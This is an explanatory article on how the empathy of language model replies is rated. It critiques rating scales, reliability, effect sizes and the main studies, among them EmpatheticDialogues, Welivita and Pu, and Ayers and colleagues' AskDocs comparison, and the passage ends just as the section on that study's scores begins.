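# Measuring Empathy in Language Model Responses

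## What an empathy rating measures and how it is made

Empathy, in everyday use, is the ability to understand what another person feels and respond with care. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have taken worries about illness, grief and relationships to large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. The Association for Psychological Science's 2026 overview, *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, reports surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. To judge how well the programs respond, researchers usually ask people to read the replies and score how empathetic they are. Often the same people, or others like them, also score a reply to the same message written by a doctor, a therapist or a member of the public, and the researchers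 compare the average scores.

An empathy rating is a reader's judgement of a piece of text. The conclusions it can support depend on what the reader took empathy to mean and how the researchers set up the rating task.

### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Psychotherapy researchers faced this measurement problem decades before chatbots. In *The empathy cycle*, the psychologist Barrett-Lennard (1981) divided an empathic exchange into three phases. After someone says something that matters to them, the listener resonates with it inwardly (felt empathy), then tries to convey that understanding (expressed empathy). Finally, the speaker becomes aware, or does not, of having been understood (perceived empathy). Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), who pooled studies of empathy in psychotherapy, adopted this scheme as perhaps the most practical one available.

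One phase of empathy can occur without the next. A therapist may understand a client well but decide that this is the wrong moment to speak, or may speak and find the client too anxious to take it in. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, therefore expected measures of different phases to correlate only modestly. He cites supporting evidence that judges' scores for therapists' responses usually correlated weakly, and sometimes not at all, with clients' own reports of feeling understood. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' ratings of their clinicians were unrelated to the clinicians' ratings of themselves. The patients' ratings were associated with better results on all four measures of how the patients felt, while the clinicians' ratings were associated with none. Ratings from outside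 judges, recipients and writers therefore provide different evidence and are not interchangeable.

The scheme is also difficult to apply to language models. Barrett-Lennard did not count a reply as expressed empathy if the listener had merely observed the words and mirrored back their substance in a concerned manner, with no inner response. A model's reply may never qualify under that definition. Most research on models drops the requirement for an inner response and treats expressed empathy as words that show understanding or concern, whatever the writer feels. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) defend this change in *SENSE-7*. They define empathy through behaviour that a user can observe, because the standard human questionnaires contain first-person statements about one's own character, and nobody can meaningfully interview a program about its character.

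Researchers also distinguish between kinds of empathic response. Cognitive empathy means understanding what someone feels and why. Affective empathy means sharing the feeling or responding to it emotionally. Compassion adds concern for the person and a wish to relieve the suffering. The Association for Psychological Science overview describes a proposal by the psychologist Mark Davis and his co-authors that researchers name the part of empathy they mean instead of making claims about "empathy" in general. They object that people assume different phenomena are the same because they share a name, an error known as the jingle fallacy. If a survey question uses the word "empathy" without defining it, each rater picks a meaning, and the researcher never learns which.

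A reader can judge some of these qualities from text much better than others. The reader can partly judge cognitive empathy by comparing the reply with the message to see whether it shows an understanding of the situation, though only the person who wrote the message knows whether the reply matched what they felt. The reader can't judge affective empathy, because a sentence such as "my heart aches for you" shows only that the writer claims a feeling, and a model can produce that claim as easily as a person can. With compassion, the reader can see the wording of concern and any offer of help, but not the motive or what happens afterwards. What happens afterwards matters to patients. Those interviewed for *Sympathy, empathy, and compassion* preferred compassion to the other two, and distinguished it by, among other things, action and small acts of kindness beyond what duty required.

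### One rating from start to finish

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) gives an example of how an empathy rating is made. The three psychologists took patients' questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask physicians medical questions. For each question, they had a physician's reply from the forum and a reply from ChatGPT. Ayers and colleagues had collected both replies for a comparison published in 2023.

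In one message, a panicked 28-year-old writes that a cardiologist is checking for a coarctation of the aorta, a narrowing of the body's main artery. The patient has read that people who go untreated from infancy live to 35 on average. The physician opens with sympathy and says that an examination and tests must come first. The physician then addresses the number that caused the panic, explaining that a life expectancy is a statistic, that this one describes people who never get treatment, and that "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT also opens with sympathy and calls the anxiety understandable, but it never mentions the 35-year figure. It explains what a coarctation is, recommends a thorough evaluation, says that the outlook depends on many factors, and ends by suggesting a mental health professional.

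Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 adults in the United States who do paid online tasks through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked each person to imagine being the patient, read the patient's question and one reply, and answer five questions. For one of these, the person rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The researchers kept the 1,454 people who passed an attention check, remembered who they had been told wrote the reply, and accurately summarised the patient's question. About 22 people rated replies to each patient's question, and roughly half of them read ChatGPT's reply. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each reply and compared the averages across questions. The mean was 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians.

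Those two numbers leave out a good deal. The wording combines empathy with bedside manner, which also includes courtesy and patience. A rater who cares most about acknowledgement of feelings might rate ChatGPT's reply to the 28-year-old higher, while one who looks for an understanding of exactly what frightened the patient has reason to prefer the physician's. Each would give a single digit, and averaging treats those digits as measurements of the same quality.

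### A single question and the CARE measure

The question about empathy or bedside manner is a Likert item, which the rater answers on an ordered scale. A single item is quick enough for raters to answer hundreds of times. Health researchers who measure empathy between patients and clinicians more often use a multi-item questionnaire that has already been tested on patients.

The best known measure in this field is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. *The CARE Measure* (Mercer, 2004) sets out the form, on which a patient rates "today's consultation" on ten items. The patient rates how good the doctor was at putting them at ease, letting them tell their story, really listening, taking an interest in them as a whole person, understanding their concerns, showing care and compassion, being positive, explaining clearly, helping them take control, and making a plan with them.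 Each answer runs from poor (1) to excellent (5), so totals run from 10 to 50. A patient may also tick "does not apply". Researchers accept up to two such answers or blanks per form and replace each with the average of the patient's other items. They discard forms with more than two.

The form is based on a broad definition of empathy. *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) describes relational empathy as understanding the patient's situation and feelings, communicating that understanding and checking that it is right, and acting on it helpfully. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, the developers see the first six items as mainly affective and the other four as cognitive and behavioural. This range of items has an advantage over a single item because the form specifies what counts as empathy,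 so the rater does not have to decide.

Much of that content describes a meeting between two people. The item on listening covers whether the doctor looked at notes or a computer while the patient talked, and the item on the patient's story covers interruptions, neither of which can be observed in a written answer. Even when Bikker and colleagues surveyed patients of practice nurses, about 15% ticked "does not apply" for help with taking control and about 20% for making a plan. Someone rating one paragraph of text must either tick "does not apply" for several items or infer the answers from the tone.

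Researchers have nevertheless applied the form to text. Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, had 1,133 Italians with multiple sclerosis read two answers to each of four common questions about the disease and score every answer on CARE, with one wording change to suit a digital setting. But 14 of the 15 clinical comparisons that Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* used unvalidated measures. Computer scientists have instead written rubrics such as EPITOME, which give raters separate components to score. The underlying definitions also differ between research groups, and Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, in *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, call it unclear how those definitions relate to one another or to anything observable in text.

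### Raters, blinding and the human comparator

Every comparison also depends on choices other than the scale's wording, such as who does the rating. The person who receives a reply knows best whether it felt empathetic, but recipients are hard to recruit in numbers and each can judge only replies to their own message. Third-party raters can judge any reply. Patient proxies fall between the two, judging a reply as if they had asked the question. Ruben and colleagues asked internet workers, both healthy and sick, to imagine being the patient. The raters in the Italian study were much better proxies because they had the disease in question, though none of them had sent those four questions.

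Blinding means hiding from raters whether a person or a model wrote the reply, as Maida and colleagues did. Without it, the score can reflect a rater's opinion of chatbots or doctors as well as of the text. A practised reader may still guess the author from the reply's length or phrasing, and blinding also makes the rating less like ordinary use, where people know they are typing to a program.

Researchers must also decide whether raters see replies one at a time or in pairs. Raters who see a single reply, as in the study by Ruben and colleagues, have to decide for themselves what a 3 means, and their standards vary. Seeing two replies side by side gives raters a basis for comparison and makes small differences easier to notice, but it can also make an adequate short answer seem curt next to a long one. People may also prefer a reply that gets a lower empathy rating. For the third question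 in the Italian study (does getting tired on long walks mean a relapse?), 61% preferred the neurologists' answer, but ChatGPT's answer had a slightly higher average CARE score, 32.4 against 31.6.

A finding that a model scored higher than "doctors" applies to doctors writing under the conditions of that study. The physicians on AskDocs were answering strangers on a public forum. The five neurologists in Italy drafted each answer together in online meetings and settled disagreements by consensus, which is not how a doctor answers email. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the human answers came from an expert panel, and physicians who rated the answers gave the panel 3.07 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.49. None of these writers was answering a patient they knew.

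### Reliability and validity

Two raters who read the same reply will often disagree. Inter-rater reliability expresses how far they give the same replies the same scores, on a scale where 0 means that the scores are all noise and 1 means that they depend only on which reply the rater was reading. Averaging helps, because one rater's quirks partly cancel another's. If one rater has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

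reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.4 and three raters, the reliability of the average rating is 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. With ten raters of the same quality, it would be 0.87.

"Reliability" can also mean internal consistency, which is how closely the items within a questionnaire rise and fall together. Bikker and colleagues collected CARE forms from 774 patients of 17 nurses and found an almost perfect internal consistency of 0.97 across the ten items. Patients of the same nurse agreed much less with one another. The reliability of a nurse's average score was 0.48 with 37 forms per nurse and 0.60 with 60, and would be 0.71 with 100. From these figures we can calculate that a single patient's form has a reliability of about 0.02, and that about 160 forms per nurse would be needed to reach 0.8, which Bikker and colleagues give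 as the usual standard for high-stakes assessment. These low figures do not mean that the patients answered at random, because each had been to a different consultation and the nurses differed little. The nurses' averages lay between 42.6 and 47.9, and 48% of all patients gave the maximum of 50. Raters who read identical text have a much better chance of agreeing. But a questionnaire with an internal consistency of 0.97 can still be poor at telling one nurse from another, and a paper that reports only internal consistency does not show how well its questionnaire distinguishes between the people it rates.

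High reliability of either kind does not show what the raters agree about. Suppose three raters score a hundred replies and agree closely because all three respond to politeness. Their average is a reliable measure of politeness, and adding raters with the same habit would only make it more precise. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after, and establishing it requires outside evidence. Bikker and colleagues checked CARE scores against two other measures. The scores correlated at 0.54 with patients' overall satisfaction, a related quality, and at 0.19 with how far patients felt able to understand and cope with their illness, a more distant one. Researchers seldom do even this much checking on a single item they have written for one study.

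The most familiar threat to validity is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the rating of every separate quality. The data from Ruben and colleagues are consistent with it. Besides empathy, raters scored the quality of the information, how much they trusted the reply, how good it was, and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way. ChatGPT's replies scored higher on all five, by similar margins. Partial eta squared, which measures the strength of the difference and counts as large at 0.14, was between 0.55 and 0.60 for each. The replies may have been better in all five respects, or raters may have liked them in general and scored them higher on every question. The ratings cannot show which, so they are weak evidence that ChatGPT did well on empathy in particular.

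Despite the halo effect, patients in the Italian study could be more satisfied with an answer without finding it more empathetic. They rated the neurologists' answer to the question about walking clearly higher on satisfaction, 3.63 to 3.22 on a five-point scale, but gave the two answers almost level CARE scores.

### How large a difference is

Studies use different scales, so a gap of 0.65 on a five-point item cannot be compared directly with a gap of 1.4 on the 40-point span of CARE. Researchers usually convert such gaps to a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If one set of replies averages 3.6, another averages 2.8, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the SMD is 0.8, which textbooks call a large effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reply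 from the higher group scores above a random reply from the lower group about 71% of the time, and below it in more than a quarter of pairings. The 71% figure is called the probability of superiority, and it is often easier to interpret than the SMD.

The SMD depends on which standard deviation the difference in means is divided by. If each score in the toy case comes from one rater with a reliability of 0.4, 60% of the variance within each group is rater noise. Averaging three raters' scores cuts that noise variance to a third, which lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.77 and raises the SMD from 0.8 to 1.03, although the replies are unchanged. Ruben and colleagues report an SMD of 0.56 for the gap between 3.25 and 2.60, which is consistent with dividing by the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies. Dividing by the standard deviation of the replies' own scores,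 about 0.78, gives 0.83 from the same data.

In the study by Maida and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists on CARE after adjustment for the patients' characteristics. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 9, so the SMD is around 0.15 and the probability of superiority is about 54%, where 50% would mean no difference. With over a thousand raters, a difference of that size is statistically significant, so Maida and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's answers provided more empathy. Nearly all of the difference came from the question about summer tiredness, where the gap was more than five points. The neurologists scored higher on the question about antibiotics.

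### Whose definition of empathy

All of this assumes that raters share an idea of what empathy is. The psychologist Judith Hall thinks the word is too vague for both researchers and laypeople, and that they should talk about specific behaviours instead. In *What is clinical empathy?* (2021), Hall and colleagues tested how much definitions differ by asking 150 undergraduates, 152 members of the community, 89 cancer patients and 95 physicians how well each of 49 things a physician might do fitted their own definition of empathy in a physician. The answers fell into three dimensions, which they named Relationship Oriented, Emotionally Involved, and Conscientious and Reassuring.

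Physicians endorsed emotional involvement notably more than patients did. This is a little surprising, because a definition common in medical education, quoted in *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat*, treats clinical empathy mainly as understanding the patient and only secondarily, if at all, as feeling. Bennett-Weston and Howick add in *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* that most published definitions are based on practitioners' views. Patients and physicians both tied empathy to relationship-oriented behaviour more strongly than the students and community members did. Ruben and colleagues, drawing on a wider set of studies, instead report that laypeople link empathy to the quality of the relationship and physicians link it to their own emotional experience, so only the finding about physicians' emotions looks settled.

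Choosing who rates a text therefore also means choosing a definition of empathy. Physicians, patients and online crowd workers may rank the same two replies differently even when all of them rate carefully, and healthy people who imagine themselves ill may still score by a healthy person's idea of empathy. All four groups agreed on one dimension, Conscientious and Reassuring, which they ranked last, and reassurance is one of the easier things to put into a written reply.

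## Crowd ratings of short replies in the EmpatheticDialogues dataset

Computer scientists were scoring the empathy of chatbots well before ChatGPT, and many of them used the same dataset. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of 24,850 short typed chats about emotional experiences. They worried that chatbots trained on social media would pick up the aggressive and callous replies people post there. They wanted to give models examples of one person responding to another with understanding, and to test whether the models had learned from them.

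In their review of the field, *Empathetic Conversational Systems*, Raamkumar and Yang (2022) counted 26 studies that had used the dataset. By then, the three questions that Rashkin and colleagues had asked crowd workers were the most popular way to collect human ratings, so any fault in those questions affects years of results.

### Who wrote the conversations

Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker was offered a few emotion words, such as "proud", "afraid" or "nostalgic", chose one, and described in one to three sentences a time when they had felt that way. There were 32 emotion words, and the researchers kept their use roughly balanced by offering workers the ones used least so far. Workers then chatted in pairs, with one as the speaker, who told their story, and the other as the listener, who replied. They swapped roles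 in a second chat. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description, and had to work out the feeling from what the speaker typed.

In a chat labelled "afraid", the speaker mentions strange noises around the house at night. The listener answers "oh no! That's scary!" and asks what the speaker thinks it is. The speaker says that not knowing is the worrying part. The chat ends with the listener saying they are sorry to hear it and wish they could help. Most chats are about this long, with an average of 4.31 utterances per conversation and 15.2 words per utterance. Some listeners put in less effort. When one speaker describes the joy of a favourite meal, enchiladas, the listener says only "nice" and "really?"

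A small number of people wrote a large part of the dataset. The median worker took part in 8 conversations, but the mean was 61. After collecting roughly the first 10,000 conversations, Rashkin and colleagues limited the most active workers to 100 each. They also checked samples of those workers' conversations by hand.

The 32 labels name the speaker's emotion. As *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) notes, the dataset has no labels for empathy itself. Listeners had instructions to be empathetic, and a model trained on their replies learns to imitate them whether or not they succeeded.

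### What the human listeners did

*A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020) classifies listeners' sentences by intent. For each of eight basic emotions, an expert went through 20 conversations and gave every listener sentence the label that best described its intent. The 521 sentences fell into 15 types. Questions made up 24%, acknowledgements such as "that sounds like double good news" 22%, agreement 10% and consolation 8%. Only 5% expressed sympathy in the sense of "so sorry to hear that". Listeners brought up an experience of their own in about 4% of the sentences and disapproved in 1%.

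Only one person did the labelling, so we can't know whether a second would have agreed. Welivita and Pu then trained a classifier to label the rest of the dataset, and the proportions of each label were similar. The classifier labelled about 66% of test sentences correctly, which is respectable with 41 possible labels but still leaves about a third wrong.

They also found that listeners mostly answered the speaker's opening message with a question or an acknowledgement, and that their replies grew more emotional towards the end, as the speaker gave more detail. In ordinary conversation, too, a listener who hears that something happened at work will usually ask what it was before offering comfort. A rater who sees only the listener's first reply will miss any comfort that came later.

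### Scoring a model by its resemblance to one reply

Rashkin and colleagues had models play the listener. Each model received the conversation so far, without the emotion label or the description, and supplied the next reply. Generative models wrote the reply one word at a time, while retrieval models compared the conversation with a large store of existing sentences and returned the best match. The researchers first trained all the models on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, then trained some of them further on EmpatheticDialogues, a step known as fine-tuning. They built some of the retrieval models on BERT, a larger pretrained network.

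Three automatic metrics compared each model with the reply that the human listener had really given.

- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words in the model's reply, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the recorded reply. Rashkin and colleagues averaged the four figures. Higher is better.
- Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the recorded reply. If *p*(*w*) is the probability that the model gave to each successive word *w* of a reply of *N* words, then perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*(*w*)). A model that gave every word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.
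- The retrieval test mixes the recorded reply with 99 others from the test set and records how often the model picks the right one. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

BLEU measures word overlap with the recorded reply, so it can score an insensitive reply above an empathetic one. In one conversation, the speaker announces a promotion and the listener answers "Congrats! That's great!" A model's reply of "You must be thrilled after working so hard for it" would score zero because it shares no words with that answer. "That's great, I never liked your boss" would score higher. Perplexity is calculated without using any of the replies the model writes. All three metrics also treat the recorded reply as the right answer, even when it is only "really?"

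Researchers used them anyway, since they cost nothing to run. Raamkumar and Yang found perplexity in 22 studies and BLEU in 18.

### Three questions for crowd workers

Besides using the metrics, Rashkin and colleagues had 221 US workers rate replies in sets of ten, each reply from a different randomly chosen model. They collected at least 100 ratings per model. The workers answered three questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) through 3 (somewhat) to 5 (very much).

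- Empathy, under the heading "Empathy/Sympathy": did the model's replies "show understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience"?
- Relevance: were the replies on topic and suited to the conversation?
- Fluency: could the worker follow the replies, and did the wording seem correct?

The first question is about understanding of feelings, which is close to cognitive empathy, and is more specific than the "empathy or bedside manner" item in the AskDocs comparisons. But its heading also includes sympathy, and a third-party rater has to guess the feelings from a line or two of text.

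The table gives the main results for the generative models and for the retrieval models built on BERT.

| Source of the reply | BLEU | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Reddit training only | 5.01 | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generative, fine-tuned | 6.27 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Generative, fine-tuned, with emotion label | 4.36 | 3.16 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Generative, fine-tuned, with topic label | 4.17 | 3.09 | 3.12 | 4.41 |
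| BERT retrieval, Reddit training and replies | 4.26 | 3.06 | 3.29 | 4.20 |
| BERT retrieval, fine-tuned | 6.21 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 4.58 |
| BERT retrieval, fine-tuned, with emotion label | 6.20 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| BERT retrieval, fine-tuned, with topic label | 6.18 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.65 |
| Human listener | – | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

An hour of fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues, using a single processor, raised the generative model's empathy rating from 2.31 to 3.25. A smaller retrieval model improved with no new training. Its rating rose from 2.82 when it drew its replies from Reddit comments to 3.45 when it drew them from what the listeners in the dataset had written.

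The ratings also show that the automatic metrics were a poor guide to perceived empathy, although fine-tuning improved both. When Rashkin and colleagues gave the fine-tuned generative model a one-word guess at the speaker's emotion from a separate classifier, its BLEU score fell by almost a third, from 6.27 to 4.36, but its empathy rating barely moved, from 3.25 to 3.16. The Reddit-only generative model scored higher on BLEU (5.01) than the version given the emotion guess, but its empathy rating was 0.85 points lower. In the retrieval test, moving from the smaller fine-tuned network to BERT raised the success rate from 57% to 66%, while the empathy rating went from 3.76 to 3.71.

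Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, provide a later and starker case. Their metric uses classifiers to rate how strongly a reply reacts emotionally, interprets the speaker's experience and explores it further. A model scores well if its levels match those of the recorded reply, whatever the wording. ChatGPT scored 64.79, below a fine-tuned Llama 3 (67.74) and the model that Ma and colleagues had trained to do well on the metric (69.43). Three graduate students from the team then rated 100 replies from each system without knowing which was which. They gave ChatGPT 4.19 for empathy, their own model 3.73 and Llama 3 3.20. Part of the reason must be that a model loses points on this metric for being more empathetic than the crowd worker it is supposed to match.

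### What the empathy question picked up

Human raters avoid that problem, but they may not have been responding to empathy in particular. In the main results table of the paper by Rashkin and colleagues, average ratings for empathy and relevance correlate at 0.97 across the 16 model rows, so the empathy averages can be estimated quite accurately from the relevance averages. Leaving out the weakest model, which could have inflated the correlation, makes almost no difference. Empathy and fluency correlate at about 0.9.

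Part of the correlation between the empathy and relevance ratings may have ordinary causes. A reply that misses the topic can hardly show understanding of the speaker's feelings, and a better model may be better at everything. The ratings are also averaged for each model, and averages can correlate closely even when individual raters distinguish the two qualities. But 0.97 is higher than these causes alone would lead us to expect. Each average has a standard error of about 0.12, so if the errors on the two questions were independent, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.92, even if the models' true scores were perfectly correlated. The errors were therefore probably correlated too. Some raters may have been generous on both questions (the halo effect), or some models may have been given easier conversations. With only 16 models, chance could also account for some of the excess.

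Six years later, Ma and colleagues asked different raters about the same three qualities, using mostly newer systems. Across the six systems they tested, the correlation between empathy and relevance is above 0.99.

Rashkin and colleagues tested more directly whether information about the speaker's emotion makes replies more empathetic by adding an emotion label, with a topic label as a control. The topic classifier was trained on internet newsgroup posts and had no information about emotions. For the BERT model, adding the emotion label raised the empathy rating from 3.71 to 3.93, and adding the topic label raised it to 4.03. The difference between those two gains is well within the noise. In the appendix, adding the five most likely emotions gave a rating of 4.08, and adding the five most likely topics gave 3.72. Adding three of either gave 3.73. For the smaller retrieval model, the emotion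 label lowered the rating from 3.76 to 3.44. These ratings show little sign of a consistent benefit from emotional information.

The best model scored 4.03 for empathy, 0.16 below the human listeners. That gap is too small to distinguish from zero with about 100 ratings each, and Rashkin and colleagues describe the empathy scores of such models as close to approaching human performance. But this was a retrieval model, which returned only sentences that human workers had written to other people about other events. Raters noticed that these sentences fitted less well, scoring them 0.57 below the human listeners' replies on relevance, but marked them only slightly lower on empathy.

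When a parent says that their son has failed his exams, a BERT model without fine-tuning selects the reply "Oh no! I'm so sorry! I hope you could pull your grade up!" The sympathy would suit almost any bad news, and the last sentence treats the parent as the one who failed. Listeners' most typical words after a speaker's message about sadness were "sorry", "oh" and "hear", so the candidate replies included many similar sentences. Raters judge empathy by whether a reply shows understanding of the person's feelings, and a stock phrase that matches the general mood seems to get most of the available points.

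### Four language models against the same listeners

These models are now obsolete, but researchers kept using the dataset because it includes a human reply to every prompt, which they could use as a baseline for newer models.

Welivita and Pu (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?*, ran the largest such comparison discussed here. They sampled 2,000 conversations, spread almost evenly over the 32 emotions, and kept only the speaker's first message and the listener's first reply. They then had GPT-4, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct reply to the same messages. They had chosen these four models from a larger group by reading sample replies and keeping the models that seemed best, so the results don't represent language models in general.

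Welivita and Pu recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, 200 for each of the five sources of replies. Each person rated ten replies from a single source as Bad, Okay or Good for empathy, relative to how they would have responded themselves. The raters did not know whether a human or a model had written the replies. The researchers kept the groups separate because a decent reply can look poor to someone who has just read an excellent one, and because a new model can be added later with a new group of raters. One group may be stricter than another, but the five groups were similar in age, gender and scores on a questionnaire about their own empathy, which reduces that risk.

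They chose the three-point scale after a pilot in which 100 people rated replies on three-point and five-point scales. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was higher on the three-point scale (0.28) than on the five-point scale (0.18), but still low. In the main study each reply received only one rating, so we can learn about the five groups of replies from the results, but almost nothing about any particular reply.

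| Source | Good | Okay | Bad | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 986 | 672 | 342 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 1,295 | 563 | 142 | 35 |
| LLaMA-2 | 1,219 | 607 | 174 | 53 |
| Mixtral | 1,192 | 603 | 205 | 61 |
| Gemini | 1,081 | 671 | 248 | 54 |

GPT-4 received 31% more Good ratings than the humans, with 65% of its ratings being Good compared with 49% of theirs. If we drew one GPT-4 reply and one human reply at random, GPT-4's would have the higher rating in 38% of pairings and the lower in 20%, and the rest would be ties.

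The significance tests treat the 2,000 ratings in each group as independent, but they came from 200 people who each gave ten. GPT-4's lead is large enough to remain significant after any correction for this. Gemini's 10% lead would fall below the usual threshold for significance if differences in strictness between people accounted for around 15% of the variation in ratings.

The models' advantage was mostly larger for happy messages than for unhappy ones. GPT-4 gained 36% over the humans on positive emotions and 27% on negative ones, and LLaMA-2 and Mixtral followed the same pattern. Gemini was the exception, gaining 6% on positive emotions (not significant) and 13% on negative ones. Each single emotion had only around 60 replies per source. Of the 128 comparisons of Good ratings (four models on 32 emotions), 28 were significant, all in favour of a model, while chance alone would produce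 about six. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it might explain any one result.

GPT-4 did best on messages about apprehension, surprise and anxiety. On apprehension, it received twice as many Good ratings as the humans. It had no advantage on sad messages, where the published percentages imply that 35 of the 61 human replies and 35 of GPT-4's were rated Good. Its gains on loneliness and guilt were 6% and 3%, and neither was significant. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort are often sad or lonely, and the study found almost no difference between GPT-4 and crowd workers on those messages.

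### Why the listeners set a low bar

One message in the study is about a grandmother who still sends food to her grown-up grandchild. The human reply, which the rater marked Bad, reads in part: "Some habits die hard. My mom's always trying to send me food still." GPT-4's reply, rated Good, called the gesture sweet and said it showed how much the grandmother cared. But the human reply is fine as chat between two strangers, since it makes a mild joke and mentions a similar experience.

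The listeners were paid to make small talk, and the quality of their replies varied a lot. A model that outscores them writes more empathetically than people do when little is at stake, but this comparison doesn't show how the model would compare with a close friend or a trained counsellor.

Welivita and Pu's design further lowered the standard the models had to beat. They kept only the listener's first reply, though their own earlier analysis had found that listeners tend to ask questions at that point and become emotional later. In one conversation from the dataset, the listener asks "Oh no, about what?" and commiserates only in the next reply. Under this design, a rater would judge the question as if it were a complete answer.

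The models also had better instructions than the crowd workers. The models' prompt told them to respond empathetically and defined cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy, using the same text as the raters' tutorial. The crowd workers had written their replies years earlier, without these definitions. This probably mattered, since in a previous study by the same researchers, GPT-4 scored higher with this prompt than with a basic one that never mentioned empathy.

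Length may also have affected the ratings, since longer replies have more room for acknowledgement. The prompt specified an average of 28 words, in line with the human replies, but every model went over, Mixtral by the most. However, GPT-4's replies were the shortest of the four models' and got the best ratings, so length can't explain the order among the models. The human replies in this sample were also long for the dataset. In 2020, Welivita and Pu counted an average of 13.69 tokens per listener turn, about half the figure here. Unless the two counts used different methods, the models would have outscored typical human replies even more easily.

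### What later researchers use instead

EmpatheticDialogues is still a useful source of everyday emotional messages. Researchers use its conversations in studies with detailed rubrics, as *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) does after filtering for negative emotions. The single empathy question and the similarity metrics are now less useful than the conversations.

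One alternative to a single overall rating is to score the components of empathy separately. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, which splits expressed empathy into emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. Raters mark each one as absent, weak or strong. Sharma and colleagues thought casual crowd work was poorly suited to labeling something this subtle, so they trained eight workers, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.69. This is far above the 0.28 in Welivita and Pu's pilot, although the raters, the texts and the form of kappa all differ. EPITOME also counts a good question as exploration, whereas a single overall rating leaves each rater to decide whether asking a question is empathetic at all.

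Other researchers have tried to capture the conversation partner's view, which third-party ratings leave out. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) measures expressed and perceived empathy separately. In *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) had pairs of people discuss upsetting news articles and collected both each person's report on their partner and third-party ratings of every turn. Comparing the two lets researchers check whether a reply that looks empathetic to an onlooker also felt empathetic to the recipient.

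## ChatGPT against physicians on a public medical forum

The best-known study in this field, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), compared ChatGPT with physicians answering medical questions, who seem a much harder standard to beat than crowd workers making small talk. Clinicians rated both sets of replies without being told which were which, and they rated ChatGPT's far higher on empathy. The study appeared in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and some news reports turned its result into the claim that chatbots were almost ten times as empathetic as doctors.

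The clinicians saw a large difference, but the "ten times" figure depends on the chosen cut-off. ChatGPT's replies were also four times as long as the physicians', and researchers still disagree about how much of the difference length explains.

### How the comparison worked

Electronic messages from patients to their doctors had multiplied during the pandemic, and Ayers and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot could help draft answers. They couldn't test this on actual patient messages because ChatGPT did not comply with the US privacy law for health data, and removing every identifying detail might have changed the questions. Instead, they used the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, which had about 474,000 members at the time. Anyone may reply there, but moderators check health professionals' credentials and show them beside their replies.

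The researchers randomly selected 195 questions posted in October 2022 that a verified physician had answered. On 22 and 23 December, they pasted the full text of each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, running GPT-3.5, and saved the response. They do not report giving it any instructions about tone or length, whereas Welivita and Pu told their models to be empathetic.

Five clinicians rated the replies, three for each question. Their specialties were pediatrics, geriatrics, internal medicine, oncology, infectious disease and preventive medicine. They read the patient's question and then both replies, in random order and without phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply, then rated "the quality of information provided" from very poor to very good, and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" as not empathetic (1), slightly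 empathetic (2), moderately empathetic (3), empathetic (4) or very empathetic (5). Each reply's score was the average of its three ratings.

Clinicians chose the reply they preferred before scoring either one for empathy, so their preference may have influenced the empathy scores through a halo effect.

### The scores

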